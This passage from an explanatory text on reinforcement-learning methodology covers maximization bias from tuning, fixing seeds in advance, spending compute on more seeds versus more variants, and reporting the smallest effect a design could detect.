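Settings that a researcher picks because they scored best look better than they are, which Patterson and colleagues call maximization bias. Suppose ten settings of one algorithm are equally good, and each has three runs and the standard deviation of 158 points from the invented data. The standard error of each average is 91 points, and the best of the ten averages will on average be about 140 points above the true mean. With 100 settings, it will be about 230 points above, almost half of B's lead over A.

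The usual remedy is to tune on one set of seeds, then run the chosen setting on fresh seeds and report only those results. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable start but note that the fresh runs do not account for the risk of having picked the wrong setting. They suggest resampling the runs of every setting many times and choosing a setting again each time, so that the reported uncertainty includes the uncertainty from selection.

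Replacing one unlucky run biases an average of five runs. *Memory or a Clock?* avoided this by fixing every seed before any run began, using the three pilot seeds and 27 more drawn from a generator with a stated starting number. Tuning used three other seeds, which the study excluded from every evaluation. The final comparison used 20 new seeds and 64 maps that no earlier run had used, and the software allowed only one analysis of those maps, committed in advance. The researcher added some agents after looking at partial results and labelled them exploratory.

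### When more runs are out of reach

Among 18 papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning that used MuJoCo robot tasks, Mathieu and colleagues counted 11 with three to five runs and only three with more than ten. Some of those researchers could probably have used the same compute to run more seeds on fewer variants and tasks. For example, sixty runs can cover four variants on five tasks with three seeds each, or two variants on three tasks with ten seeds each. The first design suits a claim about the average over a benchmark, because the average pools results across tasks. On a single task, a comparison with three seeds can detect only gaps of about three standard deviations or more.

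If more runs aren't possible, the paper can report the smallest gap its design had a good chance of detecting. An experiment with five runs per algorithm and a standard deviation of 5 points has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, and would probably miss any gain below about 7 points. Verma calls a 2-point gain from one seed "a hope" and would report the number of seeds with every gain.

Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing a question that the available compute can answer. They separate demonstrations, which explore what a system can do, from scientific studies, which aim at a deeper understanding of algorithms. One successful run is enough to demonstrate that an algorithm can solve a task, but finding out how often it does so, or whether it beats another algorithm, takes many more. They also describe handicapping the new method, for example with a smaller network. This rules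 out an unfair advantage as the explanation for a win, but it doesn't rule out luck, so it doesn't reduce the number of seeds needed.
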